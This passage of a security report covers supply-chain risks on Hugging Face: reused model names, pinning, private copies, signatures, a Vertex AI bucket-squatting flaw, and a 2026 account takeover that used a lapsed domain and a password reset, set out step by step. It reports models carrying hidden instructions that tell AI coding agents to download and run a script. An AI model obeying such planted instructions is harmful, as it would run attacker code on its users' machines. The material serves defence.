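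They give no date for the audit, but it probably took place around mid-2025. They direct readers to a check they wrote for Bandit, a free tool that searches Python code for security mistakes. SourceForge (2025) lists this check, added by Hinds, among the changes in Bandit 1.8.6, whose files date from 3 July 2025. Developers could therefore already detect unpinned downloads in their code automatically two months before Unit 42 published its study.

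The audit measured whether repositories pinned the models they used, and most of those it counted as unsafe may never have been open to model namespace reuse. An unpinned reference to a company's model is safe from that attack as long as the company keeps its account. Hinds and Kammel were mainly concerned with somebody breaking into a publisher's account, and they strictly counted branch names and tags as unsafe. That strict standard is also the right one for a recreated path. The result means that when an author name becomes available, very few of the projects using it are likely to have a working pin.

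According to its documentation, Bandit's B615 check flags downloads that specify no version, or only a branch or tag. Bandit scans the code without contacting the Hub, so it can't detect whether a model's author is still active. However, the check takes little enough computing to run on every change to a program.

### Keeping a private copy

For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano advised scanning and verifying the repository, then cloning it to storage that the organisation trusts. Programs then load the model from that storage instead of the Hub, so a takeover or deletion there doesn't affect them. With such a copy, the clinic could keep using toothfAIry after DentalAI had left. Microsoft's stored copies give customers of its newer catalog much the same protection.

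As with Microsoft's copies, the protection depends on when the organisation makes its copy and how it updates that copy. A nightly job that refreshes the copy should request a pinned commit, and someone should test any new version before the organisation's programs can use it.

Private copies suit companies better than small open-source projects, whose users usually download the model themselves. Such a project could upload a copy under its own account if the licence allows, but it would then have to keep that account open because its users would depend on it.

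### Searching code for abandoned names

The third measure is to find vulnerable references before an attacker does. Saraf and Balassiano warned that these can appear in unexpected places, including default settings, comments and the explanatory text inside programs. A team can extract every model path from its code, check that each author still exists, and look for redirects to a different author. It can then switch to the new path for models that were transferred, and remove references to deleted models or use private copies.

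The search needs repeating because an author can delete the account later. Like Google's daily scan, it can also miss a name that an attacker has already registered. A stronger check would be to confirm that the repository still contains the commit the team first reviewed. A recreated repository with new files would fail this check even if its author existed. The check would cause some false alarms because legitimate owners occasionally rewrite a repository's history.

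Searching a company's own source code may miss some of the models it uses. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for 16,977 Hub models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. Of these repositories, 111 also produced software packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company that runs someone else's image may never see the code that names the model.

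These models had been flagged for unsafe contents, and their authors had not necessarily left the Hub, so the figures don't measure exposure to model namespace reuse. But they do show that references to a model can remain long after there is reason to remove them. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared 594 times across 449 repositories.

### The Kokoro takeover

In November 2026 the researcher Alon Hertz disclosed that his team had taken over the Hugging Face account behind Kokoro-82M, a text-to-speech model that had more than 180 million downloads. *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how the team gained control. The takeover did not involve an abandoned author name. The model's publisher, who uses the name Hexgrad, had last updated it in April 2025.

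The takeover took three steps:

1. The researchers found the web domain hexgrad.com in a public file about donations and saw that the publisher no longer held it.
2. They registered the domain themselves.
3. They used the ordinary password reset to get into the publisher's account.

Hugging Face's systems did not flag the change of control as suspicious. The researchers could then have published files as Hexgrad, and the files would have looked like an official update to users.

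Instead, they altered the weights of the model, Kokoro, on their own computer, so that the speech it produced differed from the text it received. This took 87 seconds on a gaming graphics card. They left the program code, configuration and voice file unchanged. Antipov reports that Hertz had notified Hugging Face, which had not responded publicly when the findings came out, and that there was no evidence of anyone distributing an altered Kokoro.

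Name retirement would not have helped, because the account never closed. A scan for orphaned models would have missed its models for the same reason. The weak point was the email domain, which Hugging Face does not control. Hugging Face could, however, ask for more proof of identity when someone resets the password of a popular, long-inactive account.

Pinning would have protected users if the researchers had uploaded the altered weights, because the upload would have created a new commit and pinned programs would have kept requesting the old one. Those programs would still have worked, unlike programs that pin a deleted model, because the old commit would have remained in the repository. An intruder could have broken them by deleting the repository, but could not have made them load the altered weights.

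Malware scanners might well have missed the change, because the altered file contained no harmful code and kept the same structure and a similar size. According to Antipov, a test with a different account showed that Hugging Face would not necessarily detect such a replacement. A user could compare the file's hash with an earlier one, or transcribe the speech and check it against the text, though transcription could miss a change that affected only a few rare phrases.

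Unit 42's example of wrong dental diagnoses was hypothetical, but Hertz's team showed that changing a model's output can be quick and cheap, at least for a small speech model. The number of programs at risk can't be determined from Kokoro's download total, just as it couldn't be from the "sberbank-ai" downloads.

### What signatures would add

A cryptographic signature would tie a model to its publisher and not just to a name on the Hub. The publisher calculates a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Somebody who registered DentalAI's old name would not have DentalAI's private key, so a program that required DentalAI's signature would reject the replacement model. Unlike a pin, this check can accept new versions automatically if the same publisher signed them.

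For this to work, users must get the public key from outside the repository, since an attacker could put a different key there along with a matching signature. Their software must also reject unsigned files. If Dentalligence bought DentalAI's models and signed them with a new key, users would need a trustworthy way to learn of the change.

Whether a signature would have stopped an altered Kokoro depends on how the publisher signed the model. The researchers could not have reached a key stored only on the publisher's computer. But some signing systems identify the signer by an email account, and whoever controls a lapsed domain can receive email sent to its addresses. Even a valid signature shows only who published a model, not whether the model is harmless.

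Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found in the code included a check of where the model came from. This suggests that signing alone would protect few of these projects, because their programs don't check for a signature. The evidence about adoption is indirect, though. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others, and a search for common patterns would miss a handful of projects that did check signatures. The study also did not measure how many publishers sign their models.

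### Misplaced trust in other names

Unit 42 found a similar weakness in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that the software first placed a customer's model in a cloud storage area called a bucket. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the software built a name from the customer's project and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not whether the customer owned it.

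An attacker could therefore create the bucket first, receive the customer's upload and replace the model before Vertex AI read it. Unit 42's test replaced the model about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Vertex AI read the file about a second later. The attack worked only against customers who relied on the default bucket name and did not already have a bucket with that name.

As in model namespace reuse, the software accepted whatever it found at the expected address without checking who owned it. The difference is that the attacker claimed the name before its rightful user needed it, rather than waiting for an owner to leave. Google added a random value to the bucket name in March 2026 and a check of the bucket's owner in April. The usual download from the Hub has no equivalent ownership check.

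In their 2025 work on Vertex AI, Unit 42's researchers described their access as limited to one container. In 2026, Hadad obtained credentials from a container running a model and used them to read other models in the same Google-managed project. The earlier attack may not have allowed this, since the two tests used different kinds of deployment, but even a container with little in it can hold credentials that give access to much more.

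Names on Hugging Face can also cause trouble for Spaces, the applications that people host on the site. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Spaces, reports that Hugging Face allows people to reuse deleted account names, which supports Unit 42's account of the policy. The study also found that two Spaces could have the same web address because Hugging Face replaced the slash between the author and the application with a hyphen. For example, the application "name" by "user-space" would get the same address as "space-name" by "user".

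Hugging Face normally prevented a clash by adding random characters to the newer address. But if the owner of the first Space deleted it, an attacker could create the second Space and receive the original address. Any website that still displayed the first application would then show the attacker's application instead. Retiring old paths would not prevent this, because the attacker's path is new, so Hugging Face would have to retire the web address as well.

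### Attacks on the Hub in 2026

Unit 42 reported no criminal use of model namespace reuse in 2025, and it saw no exploitation of the Vertex AI upload flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). Criminals were active on Hugging Face in 2026, but the following cases involved fake or deceptive repositories, with no reported takeover of an abandoned name.

The security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports. Two accounts had published them as "uncensored" language models, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Two of the models hid a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

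The pair with the hidden program also show the limits of pinning. Their publisher did not add the instruction that launched the program until 26 November, so a user who had pinned an earlier version would not have received that instruction. But the harmful program was in the file from the start, so it would still have been on that user's computer.

Other attackers spread malware through Hugging Face without needing a working model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories advertising fake game cheats. At least one installer contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer found another credential stealer in a repository that had reached Hugging Face's trending list.

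These methods are easier than model namespace reuse in one respect, because an attacker can start immediately under any free name. But the attacker has to persuade people to download something new. If an attacker instead takes over an abandoned name that still has active users, existing programs download the replacement automatically, and the victims may never learn where it came from.

No criminal case is known, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A scan like malspark's can find malware in a repository regardless of its name's history, but it would probably miss a replacement model with altered weights. Hugging Face is better placed to find such cases if its records show which model paths one account gave up and another later recreated.
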